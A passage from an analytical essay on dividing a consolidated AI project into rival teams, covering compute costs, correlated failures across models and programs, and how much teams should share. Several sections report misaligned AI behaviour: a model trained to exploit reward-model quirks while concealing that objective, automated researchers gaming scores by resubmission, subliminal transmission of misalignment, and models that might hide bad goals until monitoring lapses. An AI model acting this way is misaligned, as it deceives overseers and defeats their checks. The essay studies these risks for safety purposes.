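| 15-fold: computing power grows fivefold and better algorithms cut the amount needed to a third | 3 months | 5 months | 6 months |
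| Fivefold: the trend since 2020 | 5 months | 8 months | 10 months |
| 3.6-fold: the same trend without longer training runs | 7 months | 10 months | 13 months |
| 2.5-fold: growth in the computing power of AI chips sold | 9 months | 14 months | 18 months |

Better algorithms shorten the delay because a team short of chips can wait for a method that needs fewer. The threefold yearly gain in the table is an illustration, and a team gets the full benefit only if it learns of every improvement.

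The delay from running a second team grows if computing power becomes harder to expand. Developers have increased the computing power used in training partly by training for longer, with runs lengthening by about 1.4 times a year. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, and expects developers to reach that limit around 2027. The largest laboratories' computing power has also grown faster than the world's total supply of AI computing. Epoch AI warns that this can't last once they hold much of the supply, because their growth would then depend more directly on how many chips the world makes. A consolidated project would start closer to that point because it would already have the chips of all the companies it absorbed. For such a project, nine months may be a better guess than five for the delay.

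A shortage of staff slows each team's rate of progress, whereas the formula assumes that splitting only delays each team by a fixed amount. Suppose half the researchers find fewer improvements, so that algorithms halve the computing power needed each year instead of cutting it to a third. Combined growth would fall from 15-fold to tenfold a year. Each of two teams would then reach the undivided project's one-year mark almost six months late and its two-year mark almost eight months late. The gap would keep growing unless the teams shared what they found.

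A project could also split its chips unequally. A team with a share s of the chips is ln(1/s) / ln(g) years behind an undivided project, where g is the annual growth factor. With fivefold growth, a main team with 80% of the chips is less than two months behind, while a second team with the other 20% is a full year behind. The second team would not be a hedge against the main team failing at the frontier this year, but it could still build a system good enough for a lot of routine work, which would allow some mixed deployment.

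The project could also divide only part of the work. If a fraction d of the computing is duplicated for each additional team and the teams share the rest, the project needs 1 + (n - 1)d times as much computing power to keep every team on schedule. With a fixed supply the delay becomes

ln(1 + (n - 1)d) / ln(g) years.

If two teams share all their experiments and duplicate only the final runs, d is between about 0.1 and 0.23 on Denain and Wu's figures, which means a delay of three weeks to a month and a half. However, this arrangement saves money by not duplicating the experiments that would have led the teams to different approaches.

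All these delays are relative to an undivided project, but a divided project compares more favourably with today's separate companies. If a merger pooled the chips of five equal companies and split them between two teams, each team would have two and a half times what each company had. At fivefold annual growth, each team would be almost seven months ahead of where a separate company would have been. The project could give up part of this gain for variety and still move faster than its members did alone.

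Whether a project should run rival teams depends on its lead over foreign rivals. Two equal teams would use up about as much of that lead as MacAskill wanted to keep for a pause, and a project only three months ahead would have too small a lead to run them.

### One team for each safety method

A project that can't spare the chips for a second frontier model can still divide its safety research. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends giving each research agenda its own team. Her examples include Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to judge its own answers against written principles, and Superalignment, OpenAI's programme for controlling systems smarter than people. She doesn't endorse either. The teams would meet regularly to discuss results, and could merge if one direction looked especially promising.

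Having rival teams pursue different alignment methods is a hedge against any one method failing. It costs little because every team can work on copies of the same model, but for the same reason it gives no protection if that model has a fault none of the methods can fix. Meetings between the teams would add some checking, since researchers who know a competing method are likely to ask awkward questions. Merging the teams would end the hedge, so the project would need a better reason to do it than a few good early results, especially as tight budgets will create pressure to merge anyway.

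Hastings-Woodhouse also wants a risk-monitoring team, separate from the people who manage the risks, to estimate the probability of catastrophe at each development checkpoint. This team would serve as a check and would have no method of its own to defend.

### Separate teams that look for faults

Researchers at Anthropic tested how well separate teams can find a fault deliberately hidden in a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue an objective that it would not readily disclose. Reinforcement learning often relies on a reward model, a second model that scores the first one's answers, and reward models have quirks. The researchers first taught their model about a list of supposed quirks, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. It also exploited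 others on the list that they had never rewarded it for exploiting, which suggested that it had learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

Four teams then had up to three days to investigate the model, without knowing the objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They used a mixture of data searches, carefully chosen questions and tools that break a model's internal activity into parts people can interpret. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it did not find the objective.

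The result comes from only one team with restricted access, so it doesn't show that such access is never enough. It still matters for a consolidated project because a single owner can order one team to share everything with another, while rival companies have strong commercial reasons to keep their weights and training data from each other.

In June and July 2025, without such an order, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Both used ordinary developer interfaces, with some external safety filters relaxed. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic used a version of Claude to hold more than a thousand long conversations with each model in simulated situations. Anthropic's researchers could not use tests that depended on reading a model's private reasoning.

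Anthropic found no severely misaligned models from either company, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users with plainly harmful requests, including planning attacks on sporting events. Every model except OpenAI's o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, agreeing with or flattering users when it shouldn't. OpenAI (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude models and found that they followed their developers' instructions well when users tried to override them. They resisted other manipulation less well than OpenAI's reasoning models did, and in tests of factual accuracy they refused to answer up to 70% of questions.

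The exercise was a useful but limited check. OpenAI wrote that it was already working on most of the weaknesses Anthropic found, and that some of Anthropic's stranger scenarios went beyond OpenAI's own tests. The models were already in public use, so a bad result could not have delayed their release. A Claude model scored the conversations for both companies' systems, which could have biased the scores even though it usually didn't know which model it was scoring. A consolidated project could fix the first two problems by giving the testers earlier and deeper access.

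Each company had also already paid for its own frontier model, so if one model had failed badly, users could have switched to the other. That protection came from having two models rather than from the tests, so a single-model project would not gain it by adding rival auditors to check its model.

### Automated researchers

AI systems can now do some safety research, which could make extra teams very cheap. Chen and colleagues built automated alignment researchers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten known failures to fix in small models, including deception, sycophancy and privacy violations. Five automated researchers worked on each failure in parallel and shared their results on a forum. For up to 48 hours, each one repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score from a separate evaluator.

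The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test the automated researchers had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method for seven of the failures. The automated researchers took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the automated researchers' score was the best of about 150 attempts.

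Running one automated researcher costs about $4 an hour, not counting the chips that train the models. Running five for 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 that one human researcher was paid for a full eight-hour proposal. A project could run hundreds of groups of this size.

A project with hundreds of rival teams would not automatically get hundreds of different approaches. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power-seeking, 95% used one general technique that teaches a model to prefer some answers to others. Both choices followed the dominant published research. Starting each group from a different human idea did not improve the scores. The narrow range of methods did no visible harm in these experiments, since groups that explored more widely did not score higher. But all the groups worked toward the same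 benchmarks, which defined success in advance, and variety matters more when the measure of success may be wrong.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is the main danger in research that people can't easily score. Even if the AI systems aren't attempting sabotage, their work could contain systematic errors that neither they nor human reviewers notice, and the project would wrongly conclude that its next model was safe. Adding more copies of the same AI researcher would make the conclusion look better supported without making it more reliable.

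The reviewing in Chen and colleagues' study had the same weakness, because Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code beforehand and confirmed the suspected cheating afterwards. A blind spot in that model could cause failures at every step. The monitoring caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by automated researchers that resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

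A project can therefore use automated researchers to extend a hedge cheaply if it makes them differ, for instance by building them from different companies' models or keeping some groups off the shared forum. But when Chen and colleagues removed the forum in one trial on sycophancy, the group achieved 17% of the possible improvement, down from 23%. They also tried accepting only methods that another AI system judged novel. In wider behavioural tests, the resulting method did much better on power-seeking and worse on sycophancy.

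A method from the same study could provide a cheap but partial form of mixed deployment. Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received only some of its alignment training. After training on about 2,400 examples, that early version scored 65% on a behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. A project could make a second version of its main model this way and keep it in service. Both versions would still share the same pretraining, so departments that switched from one to the other would avoid only the faults that later training had introduced.

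## Would AI systems built by rival teams still fail together?

A retrained copy of the main model is the cheapest second system a project can have, but it keeps every fault that came from pretraining. A rival team that builds its own system from scratch should avoid some of those faults, though probably not all. In experiments with ordinary software and with language models, systems from separate developers have failed together much more often than if their failures were independent.

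### Separate programmers, similar mistakes

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other. A computer runs every version and accepts the majority's answer. Some engineers have instead used two versions and a safe default. Swedish State Railways, for example, ran two signalling programs around Gothenburg and turned the lights red if their results differed. This protects passengers when one program makes a mistake, but if both make the same mistake, the results match and the light can stay green.

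*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of whether programmers working separately make different mistakes. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and checked the answers against a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

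Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. Given their individual failure rates, two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 126 times if failures were independent. This happened 1,255 times, and in two of those cases eight programs failed at once.

The students made the same mistakes without copying from each other. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all occurred at both universities.

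The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degrees. Supporters of N-version programming attacked it, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of describing it inaccurately. Knight and Leveson had claimed only that the method might deliver less than the theory predicted. A 2001 review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, *Modelling software design diversity*, reached a similar conclusion. It found clear evidence that several versions together are more reliable than one, but no agreement about how much more, and no basis for assuming that the versions fail independently.

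### Why isolation isn't enough

Eckhardt and Lee, two NASA researchers, had already worked out why isolated teams might fail together. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), they based their model on programmers' tendency to make mistakes in the same places. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen team's program fails on input x. The important point, as *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains, is that θ(x) varies across inputs because some are harder to handle correctly.

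If two teams work separately, both programs fail on input x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The squared average is the joint failure rate if failures were independent. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. A variance can't be negative, so the joint failure rate for isolated teams of this kind can be as low as the independent rate only if every input is equally hard.

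Suppose a typical program fails 0.1% of the time on 90% of inputs and half the time on the other 10%. Overall it fails 5.1% of the time.

| Number of programs | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with shared hard inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| 2 | 0.26% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 0.013% | 1.25% |
| 4 | 0.0007% | 0.63% |

Each new program has a 50% chance of failing on a hard input, so adding it removes only half of the remaining failures, compared with about 95% if programs failed independently.

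Littlewood and Miller (1989) replied that a manager can make the teams work differently. If team A must use one method and team B another, each method has its own pattern of difficulty, and the formula becomes

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to do badly on the same inputs and negative if one tends to do well where the other does badly. In *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, Littlewood points out that forced diversity could therefore in theory lead to fewer joint failures than independence would. In the example, if a different 10% of inputs is hard for each method, with no overlap, the two programs fail together on only 0.01% of inputs. If half of each method's hard inputs are also hard for the other, they fail together on 1.3%, about five times the rate under independence.

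Littlewood and Miller describe a method as a series of decisions and show that teams forced to make different decisions will probably produce programs that behave differently. Requiring two teams in an AI project to use different methods could therefore do more to reduce shared failures than putting them in separate buildings. However, nobody knows beforehand which inputs a new method will handle poorly.

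### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Across 349 models on a second test, mostly with ten options, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

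Having the same developer explained little of this agreement. After allowing for accuracy and other characteristics, it added about 2 percentage points on the first test and 7 on the second, where sharing a basic architecture added about 8. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. A project that simply picks two different suppliers could therefore end up with two nearly identical models.

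Kim and colleagues also simulated mixed deployment, with up to 20 firms each using a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewing the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked them at random. Some of the applicants rejected everywhere were presumably unsuitable, so the gap is not all error, but switching to another firm's model would not have helped them.

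Comparing models with random guessing probably overstates how alike they are, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. High accuracy can also make models look alike. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for accuracy with a measure called CAPA. If a is the agreement they observe, weighted by how likely each model thinks each answer is, and e is the agreement they would expect from independent models of the same accuracy, then

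CAPA = (a − e) / (1 − e).

A score of zero means the models agree no more than independent ones would. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Models' mistakes were more alike in the more accurate groups. This pattern also held within individual test subjects, and harder questions did not seem to explain much of it.

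A newer study of computer code found the opposite pattern, with stronger models' failures less similar to those of other models. For *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems in five languages. The results may differ partly because the researchers counted different things. Kim and Goel looked at which wrong answer a model chose, while Nogueira and colleagues looked at which tests a program failed, after excluding the 41% of programs that failed a basic check. All three studies mostly used smaller or older models, so none of them settles what happens at the current frontier.

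Nogueira and colleagues estimated how much diversity helps. A majority vote of five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%. That was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently, and that share fell to 24% when all five programs came from one model. Asking a model for an unconventional solution made almost no difference. The programs also failed together more often on unusual inputs, such as the largest sizes a problem allowed, where a backup often matters most.

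Copies of one model add even less in forecasting. If n forecasters' errors all have correlation ρ with each other, together they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), copies of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, so ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Even an unlimited number would be worth only about 1.5.

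*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. These figures overstate how much the models share flaws, because some of the correlation reflects events that nobody could have predicted. The paper defines a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, so three sensible forecasters who all gave heads a 50% chance on every toss of a coin would have perfectly correlated errors.

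A project might be able to tell how alike two models are without waiting for them to fail. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed pairs of answers together. If two answers share patterns, the second adds little to the size of the compressed file. The researchers then compared this measure of similarity with the models' shared mistakes on ten unrelated tests, using a baseline that allowed for tempting wrong answers.

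The pairs of models whose answers were least similar by this measure shared about half as many excess mistakes as the most similar pairs. Comparing the answers by meaning showed almost no such difference. But the overall relationship was modest, with a rank correlation of −0.22 after Tieman and Markou controlled for meaning and capability. A project could use the method to reject a second model that is obviously too similar to the first, but not to certify that two models are independent.

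### From wrong answers to misaligned goals

A model usually picks a wrong answer on a test because it lacks knowledge or mistakes a plausible option for the right one, but a misaligned model may know what its developers want and do something else. Comparing two models' mistakes on a chemistry test may therefore not show whether they share a bad goal.

There are still reasons to expect some connection. The data and rewards that shape what models know also shape how they behave. Eckhardt and Lee's argument about inputs also applies to situations. A task that people can't check properly, with a large reward for appearing to succeed, might lead almost any model trained to get high scores to fake success. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, nearly all were sycophantic, but only some readily helped with harmful requests. This suggests that some faults are common across developers,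 while others depend on how each company trains its models.

Joint failures could also be worse than tests indicate. A model that hides a bad goal can behave well until it has a good opportunity to act on it. If two such models wait for the same opportunity, such as a change that switches off monitoring in every department, their failures would be almost perfectly correlated even if their test results were unrelated.

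More testing wouldn't fully solve this, because the worst failures should be extremely rare. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence when software has to be that reliable. To be 95% confident that two systems fail together less than once in a billion uses, a project would need about three billion representative trials without a joint failure. The project will have to judge independence largely by what the teams share, since any shared source of failure limits how much adding teams can help.

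### Training data and the base model

All the large developers train on much of the public internet, so a mistaken belief common there can end up in every model. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) collected 12,000 answers from four models about features of the world's writing systems. The models tended to wrongly credit scripts with the same features, and these errors had an average correlation of 0.91 between pairs of models. The paper attributes this to shared training material, which is plausible, but it can't rule out similar architectures or similar training from human feedback, which the models probably also had.

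Rival teams would have to draw on the same internet for training data, but a project can require them to use different sources for the subjects where a shared mistake would be most dangerous. For example, one team might leave out fiction and online discussion about AI systems that deceive their developers, in case models learn the behaviour from it. That team's model could then be worse at spotting deception in other systems, because it would have been trained on less material about it. The teams should also produce their artificial training data separately, since examples written by one model could pass its tendencies on to both teams' models.

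That risk is much greater when teams start from copies of the same base model. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that was not a number, then trained a "student" copy of the same base model on the lists. The student then named owls as its favourite animal far more often. Misalignment spread in the same way, even after they removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

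The trait mostly failed to pass from teacher to student when the two had different base models. Cloud and colleagues also proved a mathematical result that helps to explain this. If the teacher and student start with the same weights, a small enough training step towards the teacher's outputs on any data also moves the student towards the teacher in general, or at least not away from it.

Three alignment teams that work on copies of one base model could therefore spread faults between their models through data that no reviewer or filter would flag. If a project has the budget for only one base model, it should stop the teams from training on each other's model-written data. This wouldn't remove faults that pretraining put into every copy. Removing those requires a second pretraining run with different starting weights and preferably a different choice of data.

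### Reward signals

Training models to give the answers people prefer may also make them more alike. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* attributes the similarity between copies to this training, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* lists it as one possible reason that different companies' models make similar forecasts. Goel and colleagues also found that the link between capability and similar mistakes was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. None of these studies isolates the effect of a shared reward signal on rival teams' models, but if a reward model scores answers higher for sounding confident, every team that trains against it will get a model that sounds overconfident.

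A more serious example is Anthropic's experiment with a hidden objective, in which a model learned to exploit the quirks of reward models. Teams that share a reward model could all produce systems that exploit the same quirks, and the reward model would score all the systems highly.

To separate this channel, each team would need its own human raters, its own instructions for them and a reward model trained from a different base model. The teams' systems are all supposed to do what the same government or company wants, so a project can't give the teams unrelated ideas of good behaviour. It can agree on the aims and let each team find its own way to measure them.

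### Chips, software and staff

A backup can fail along with the main system if the two share a part. The same turbopump failed in both the Thor and Jupiter missiles, and most servers use the same type of baseboard controller. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a redundant system. In AI, the equivalent could be an error in the software that splits a calculation across thousands of chips. It might slightly corrupt every model a project trains without causing a noticeable crash.

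Full separation would mean giving one team chips from a different maker and different software for training and running models. That is slow and expensive because engineers have to rewrite and retune much of their code. A cheaper precaution is to run a sample of each team's work on a second type of machine and compare the results. One fault in Knight and Leveson's experiment caused a program to return whatever was in the computer's memory, so its effect depended on the system running it. Running the program on another machine could have exposed the fault.

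Separate staff are useful too, but the student programmers at two universities 2,000 miles apart made the same errors. AI researchers read the same papers, and many have worked at the same few companies. Besides keeping the merged companies' teams apart, a project could recruit some people from outside the field's usual background, though they would take time to become useful. For the reason Littlewood and Miller gave, it should also tell the teams which important decisions they must make differently. Otherwise, two teams with no shared members may still choose the same popular method.

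### Shared tests

Teams tend to fix the problems their tests reveal, so if all teams use the same tests, the faults left in their models will be the ones those tests miss. Knight and Leveson gave each program its own 200 acceptance tests so that a common set would not filter the same faults out of every program. That filtering is welcome in an AI project, but matching results on shared tests are not independent evidence that the models are safe. Shared tests do more damage if a selector also uses them to choose the winner.

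Competing companies already share outside testers. The security contractor Irregular has tested models for both OpenAI and Anthropic, and in 2026 incidents occurred during tests it ran. Using an outside specialist is sensible because few people have the necessary skills, but one badly set up test environment can expose several developers to the same mistake. If the contractor overlooks a dangerous ability in one model, it will probably overlook it in the others.

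Many tests now use a language model as the judge, which creates another shared weakness. Kim and colleagues found that judges marked wrong answers as right when they would have made the same mistake, and so overrated models less accurate than themselves. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others and found that all nine favoured models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models judged a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and a Llama model from Meta right 67% of the time, but on a multiple-choice version of the test, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

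A project would need at least two groups of testers, each of which writes its own tests, builds its own test environments and uses judges from a different family of models. Some tests should stay secret from every development team. A second group makes a missed fault less likely, but both groups may still fail to think of the same danger.

### AI assistants that write every team's code

Teams with separate buildings, data and chips can still use the same AI system to write their code. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI systems in place of the students. They used five coding agents with 23 underlying models and asked for versions in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance tests.

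Across a million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Changing the agent often made no difference. Of the 158 pairs of programs from different agents in which both programs failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same cases. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, as the specification required. Many programs used the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

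Using several programs still helped. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three and took a majority vote in each. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. The drop in the average somewhat overstates the benefit, because one very bad program caused more than half of all the failures and the other two programs in a group could usually outvote it. Voting helped much less with the shared geometry mistake, because two programs that make the same error outvote one that is right.

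The narrow range of methods from Anthropic's automated researchers suggests that the same problem could affect research as well as code. If every team asks the same assistant what to try next, their research programmes may gradually become alike without anyone intending it.

The obvious remedy is to give each team an assistant from a different company, trained on a different base model. That is easy while several companies exist, but a project that merges them and develops only one model will have only one up-to-date assistant. It would have to keep developing a second line of models, partly for this purpose, or accept that one team uses an older and slower assistant. Ron and colleagues' results suggest that changing assistants won't be enough, so people should also write the code for the most important safety checks themselves, or at least work out the right answers independently. They should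 pay particular attention to the specification, because many of the shared failures came from its difficult or ambiguous parts, and one clear correction there can remove a fault from every team's program.

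## How much should rival teams know of each other's work?

Teams that can read each other's results every week will soon become alike, even if each has its own data, tests and coding assistant. A team that is behind will be tempted to copy the leader, and a team with an odd result to rework it until it matches. But a team that learns nothing from its rivals will repeat their mistakes and may miss a warning that could prevent an accident.

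Separation also makes agreement more informative. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and each of two teams judges it correctly 80% of the time. If they work independently and both call it safe, there is a 94% chance that it is. If the second team repeats the first team's verdict, the chance is 80%, the same as with one team. If it repeats the verdict half the time and works independently otherwise, the chance is 86%. A manager who reads the two reports can't tell these cases apart without knowing how much the teams talked.

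### Secrecy and discussion in the Manhattan Project

General Groves wanted everyone on the Manhattan Project to know only what they needed for their own job, a policy called compartmentalisation. Most workers at Oak Ridge did not know that their machines were separating uranium for a bomb. In *Groves and the Scientists* (1995), the historian Stanley Goldberg writes that Groves considered the scientists' work crucial but only one of the project's many components. That may help explain why he saw little need for most of the scientists to understand the whole project.

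Oppenheimer let scientists at Los Alamos share information across divisions. New scientists heard lectures on the whole problem of building a bomb, and staff from different divisions discussed each other's difficulties at a weekly colloquium. Groves disliked the colloquium but put up with it. In return, the Army isolated the laboratory, censored its mail and restricted travel. The open discussion probably helped Oppenheimer reorganise the laboratory quickly in 1944, because many of the people he moved to implosion already understood the problem. But it also helped Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on implosion, learn enough to give the Soviet Union a detailed description of the bomb.

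The physicist Richard Feynman described how secrecy between sites almost caused an accident. His colleague Emilio Segrè visited Oak Ridge and saw workers handling uranium solution without special precautions. The Army thought this was safe because the plant would never hold enough purified uranium for a bomb. But water slows neutrons, which makes them much more likely to split uranium-235. A far smaller amount in solution could therefore start a chain reaction and kill people with radiation. Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain the danger and told him to say that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the people there understood it. The engineers then redesigned the plant.

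Groves did have one rule that cut across the compartments. Anyone who thought a problem would delay the bomb by even a day had to telephone him directly. This got bad news to the top quickly, but people could report only problems they recognised, and the Oak Ridge workers didn't know enough physics to see that their containers were dangerous. An AI project that hides methods from its staff should still teach them which faults to look for.

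### Four teams image a black hole

Groves separated his sites to keep secrets, whereas astronomers working with the Event Horizon Telescope (EHT) separated their teams to avoid influencing each other. The EHT combines radio telescopes around the world to observe objects too small for any one of them to see clearly. In April 2017 it observed the centre of the galaxy M87, where astronomers expected to find an enormous black hole. Eight stations at six sites could record only part of the information in an image, so many images fit the data, and astronomers had to use further assumptions to choose among them.

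In *First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. IV* (2019), the EHT Collaboration says it worried about false confidence because it had fewer telescopes than usual and nobody had made a comparable image of a black hole. It therefore divided the first imaging work among four teams. The teams could not discuss their images with each other, or even mention which telescopes seemed to have poor data. Two teams mostly used CLEAN, an established method that builds an image from points of light. The other two used a newer method that searches for an image that fits the data and meets conditions such as smoothness.

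After seven weeks without contact, the teams uploaded their images to a website. The collaboration first checked numerically that the images were consistent, then compared them side by side. All four showed a ring about 40 microarcseconds across, brighter in the south, but the ring's thickness and the pattern of brightness around it differed substantially. So the collaboration had good reason to trust the ring's size more than its finer details.

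Agreement between teams can still mislead. Three teams' images had almost the same total brightness, 0.42 or 0.43 in the astronomers' units, while the fourth team's had 0.94. A separate estimate that also used other telescopes was 0.66, with a likely range of 0.56 to 0.82, so the three teams that agreed were probably all too low.

All four teams also used the same early data from a single night, so any error in it could have affected all their results. In a second stage, the collaboration ended the separation and tested three imaging programs on artificial data made from known shapes. Two of the shapes, a disc and a pair of blobs, had no ring, so the tests could show whether a program tended to produce a ring where there was none. The collaboration then chose settings that worked well on all the shapes.

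In 2022 Makoto Miyoshi and two colleagues reanalysed the public data and argued that the ring was an artefact of gaps in the telescope's coverage. The collaboration rejected this, and other outside groups had also found a ring. Observations from 2018, which added a telescope in Greenland, showed a ring of the same size. They were better evidence against Miyoshi's objection than the agreement of four teams that had all used data with the same gaps.

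### Two detectors on one accelerator

The EHT teams worked apart for seven weeks, but two groups at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, have done so for decades. ATLAS and CMS each have thousands of scientists, and both study collisions in the same accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider. They built different detectors, so a fault in one is unlikely to appear in the other. For example, ATLAS measures the energy of photons with liquid argon, while CMS uses crystals.

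Both groups were looking for the Higgs boson, a particle theorists had predicted in 1964. In December 2011 they announced weak hints of it at roughly the same mass, so each knew where the other had seen something. During the next round of work, each group kept its own physicists from seeing the part of the new data where the particle might appear until they had fixed their method of analysis. This stopped them from adjusting their methods, even unconsciously, to produce the expected signal. On 4 July 2012 both groups announced a new particle with a mass of about 125 gigaelectronvolts. Each had enough evidence to meet the field's usual standard for a discovery, or very nearly. They later combined their data to measure the mass more precisely.

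Two separate detectors can show the same false signal by chance. In December 2015, both groups reported a small excess of photon pairs at about 750 GeV, which might have been another new particle. Neither claimed a discovery, but theorists wrote hundreds of papers about it. By August 2016, the groups had collected several times as much data and the excess had disappeared. It had been a chance fluctuation in both detectors. Each group held its own experiment to a high standard of proof, which kept them from treating weak agreement as strong evidence.

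ATLAS and CMS rely on the same accelerator, much of the same theory and some of the same simulation software. They are a good model for AI teams that audit one system separately, but their agreement couldn't reveal an error in something they share.

### Zollman's model of scientists who share too much

The astronomers and physicists separated their teams to avoid bias. The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed that contact can also mislead researchers who are honest and unbiased. His 2007 paper, *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, begins with four medical researchers. Each chooses between an old treatment that everyone understands and a new one that might be better or worse. They learn about the new treatment only if someone tests it, and each tests it only if they think it is probably better.

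Suppose the new treatment is better, but the two researchers who test it both get slightly discouraging results. Each result is 40% likely if the treatment is better and 60% likely if it is worse, so a researcher who sees one such result should multiply the odds that the treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. The table shows how confident each researcher is that the treatment is better.

| Researcher | Before the tests | After, if nobody shares | After, if everybody shares |
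| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (uses the old treatment) | 33% | 33% | 18% |
| B (uses the old treatment) | 49% | 49% | 30% |
| C (tests the new treatment) | 51% | 41% | 32% |
| D (tests the new treatment) | 66% | 56% | 46% |

If nobody shares, D still thinks the new treatment is better and tests it again, which gives the group a chance to discover its mistake. If everybody shares, all four go back to the old treatment and never discover it. The chance of two such results is 16%.

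Zollman then simulated larger groups, with 10,000 runs for each arrangement. Groups settled on the worse option more often when everyone saw every result than when they were arranged in a ring, where each person saw only two neighbours' results. The ring was slower because good news also had to pass from neighbour to neighbour. He found the same trade-off when he tried every possible network of six people.

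*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran Zollman's simulations with different success rates and group sizes. Zollman had assumed that the old treatment succeeds 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. With ten researchers each treating 1,000 patients per round, the ring's advantage was below two percentage points when the new treatment's success rate was 51%, and it vanished at 52.5%. The advantage also shrank in larger groups. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, full sharing led to the right answer 99.1% of the time, after an average of 20 rounds. The ring was right every time but took an average of 1,977 rounds.

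Rosenstock and colleagues concluded that less contact helps only when there are few researchers, little data in each round and a small difference between the options. In *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), a review of the field, Zollman himself writes that variety matters mainly for difficult problems and that many ways of preserving it slow agreement.

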